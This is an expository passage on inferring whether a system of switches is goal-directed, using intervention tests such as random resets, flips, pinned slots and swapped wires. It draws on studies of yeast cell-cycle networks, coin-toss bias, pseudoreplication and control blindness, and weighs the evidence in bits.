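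The repeated pattern could have several causes. Somebody may have glued the levers in place. Each lever may have a spring that pulls it to one end of its slot. Or a controller may check the switches and move any that are wrong. All three make the same pattern almost certain every morning, so the observer can't tell them apart by watching for more mornings and has to interfere with the panel.

Suppose each lever also has a side channel, a longer route between the two ends of its straight slot. The observer can then block the slot with a pin and leave the side channel open.

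| Test | Glue | Springs | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the levers at random before a run | they do not move | the pattern returns | the pattern returns |
| Flip five levers midway | they do not move, or they break loose and stay flipped | the levers return | the levers return |
| Flip a lever and pin its slot, with the side channel open | no way of moving to block | the lever presses against the pin | the lever returns by the side channel |

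The first two tests check for the convergence Flint describes, from many starting points and despite disturbances, and glue fails both. A single trial with five switches could miss a fault in the other fifteen. Four trials of five switches each, with no switch in common, are enough to test every switch once. To find out whether switches affect each other, the observer would also need to try other combinations from the 15,504 possible sets of five.

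Biologists have run similar tests on models of real networks of on/off parts. Li, Long and colleagues, in *The Yeast Cell-Cycle Network Is Robustly Designed*, modelled eleven proteins that control cell division in budding yeast and started the model from all 2,048 combinations. It reached the state in which a real cell waits before dividing from 1,764 of them (86 per cent). Davidich and Bornholdt (2007), in *Boolean network model predicts cell cycle sequence of fission yeast*, did the same with ten proteins in fission yeast, and 77 per cent of the starts led to the corresponding state. When they flipped one protein partway through the cycle, the model still reached that state in 90 cases out of 100.

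The budding yeast model reduces 11 bits of uncertainty about the starting state to 0.8 bits about the final one. But when Li and colleagues built random networks with the same numbers of parts and connections, 10.3 per cent had a basin of attraction at least as large, so the size of the yeast's basin amounts to only 3.3 bits. The yeast model's paths to the final state are more unusual because they merge into a common route. Only 0.25 per cent of the random networks matched the yeast model in this respect, which amounts to 8.6 bits. If the switches on the panel influence each other, the observer should make a similar comparison with random networks before treating convergence as a sign of design.

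### The blocked slot

The pin distinguishes springs from a controller because a spring has only one way to move its lever. William James, the psychologist, used this test in *The Principles of Psychology*, in a passage quoted in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*. Iron filings fly towards a magnet along a fixed path, so if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against it for ever instead of going round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he keeps the same goal and changes his path, by climbing the wall or finding another way.

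However, a mechanic could add a second spring that pulls the lever through the side channel whenever the slot is blocked. This device would pass the test without checking any switch. The observer can then try obstacles the mechanic is unlikely to have expected. Each one adds another spring to the mechanical description, so prediction scores increasingly favour the controller description.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more general test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. On the panel, the observer could swap two wires so that lever 3 works switch 7 and lever 7 works switch 3. If the pattern needs switches 3 and 7 in different positions, springs would return the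 levers to their usual positions and leave both switches wrong. A controller that pursues the pattern of switches would learn to move the levers differently.

A failure in this test is harder to interpret than a success, because the controller may not have detected the change. Kenton and colleagues require that the system be able to learn of the change, for instance through repeated trials, so the observer should leave the wires swapped for several nights. Some controllers will fail even then. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, so by their definition it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

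The same reasoning applies to the glue. Glued levers have no goal, but the person who glued them may have chosen the pattern for a purpose, and might have chosen another if the wiring had been different. An observer who finds glue must therefore still look in the panel's history to learn where the pattern came from.

### How each step can go wrong

An observer who follows these steps can still reach the wrong conclusion, but the common errors leave signs.

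| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| A bad baseline | with the process disconnected, the switches are not on half the time, or some of them tend to agree |
| An ordering added after looking | it is missing from the list made beforehand, or nobody knows how many orderings and mornings the observer considered |
| Runs that are not independent | each run starts where the last one ended, or all the runs share something that could fix the result |
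| Too few kinds of disturbance | every disturbance so far is one that the rival explanations would also survive |

Even coin tosses don't quite match the usual baseline. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people. Heads came up 50.0 per cent of the time, but the coins landed on the side that started facing up 50.8 per cent of the time. For one person, the figure was 60.1 per cent. Suppose the process behind the panel is a person with that bias who tosses a coin for each switch, always starting with heads up, and turns the switch on for heads. Each switch is then on about 60 per cent of the time, and 17 or more are on in 1.6 per cent of runs. The result scores 6.0 bits instead of 9.6, and naming the ordering uses up all 6.0. With the average bias of 50.8 per cent, the result would still score 9.3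 bits.

This error matters much less for the repeated pattern. Even if every switch favoured its observed position by 60 to 40, the five mornings would still yield 53 net bits. Hidden links between switches would matter more. If bars behind the panel joined the switches in four groups of five, so that each group could take only two positions, there would be 16 possible settings. Five mornings would then agree by chance once in 65,536 attempts, rather than once in 10<sup>24</sup>.

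The 6-bit deduction is too small if the observer added an ordering after looking or left a search uncounted. If the observer watched the panel for 100 mornings and reported only the best, choosing the morning would subtract another 6.6 bits, leaving the 17 switches at −3 net bits. Grosso and colleagues show that deciding what to count can be hard. A student may correct for one analysis, while the head of the laboratory could correct for every analysis done there and find the same bump less surprising. Grosso and colleagues recommend that researchers state which range of searches they corrected for. Physicists also require a local p-value of about one in 3.5 million, or 21.7 bits, before they claim a discovery, which leaves a margin for searches that nobody counted.

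The five mornings are worth 100 bits only if they are five separate runs. If the process did nothing after the first night, the switches stayed where they were, and the observer has one run, worth −1 net bits. Counting that run as five would be what biologists call pseudoreplication. In a typical case, researchers treat a few pregnant rodents and then count each pup as a separate test of the treatment. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found pseudoreplication in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, say it affects more than half of published experiments in some fields.

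Bartoš and colleagues found about 57 bits of evidence for the same-side bias when they treated all the coin tosses as independent, but about 11 bits in their main analysis, which allows for differences between people. The observer can make the panel's morning runs more independent by scrambling the levers each evening and changing whatever else the runs share, such as the operator or the power supply.

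An observer who tries too few kinds of disturbance may mistake a side effect for the target. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a video of two pens pulling on a knotted pair of rubber bands over a whiteboard. One person moved the first pen about, while the other was told to keep the knot over a dot and had to make opposite movements. The second pen left a complicated line on the board. None of the 102 viewers in the first study guessed the instruction, and some thought the person was drawing two kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 13 per cent of those new to the demonstration got it right. Telling viewers to watch the knot barely helped, as 5 out of 40 answered correctly, compared with 4 out of 39 who had watched the pen.

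Suppose the switches work lamps of different strengths, and the process keeps the room at a certain brightness. It might choose the same lamps on five equally dark mornings, and restore exactly the same pattern after the observer flips five switches. All the tests on the switches would then suggest that the pattern was the goal, even though the process was controlling the brightness.

*To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes a procedure that psychologists who study control use in such cases. The researcher guesses which variable the system is controlling, disturbs that variable, and watches whether the system cancels the effect. If it doesn't, the researcher makes another guess. In the room with the lamps, the observer could open the blinds. If the pattern of switches changes and the brightness stays the same, the process was controlling the brightness, and the twenty switches were only its means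 of doing so.
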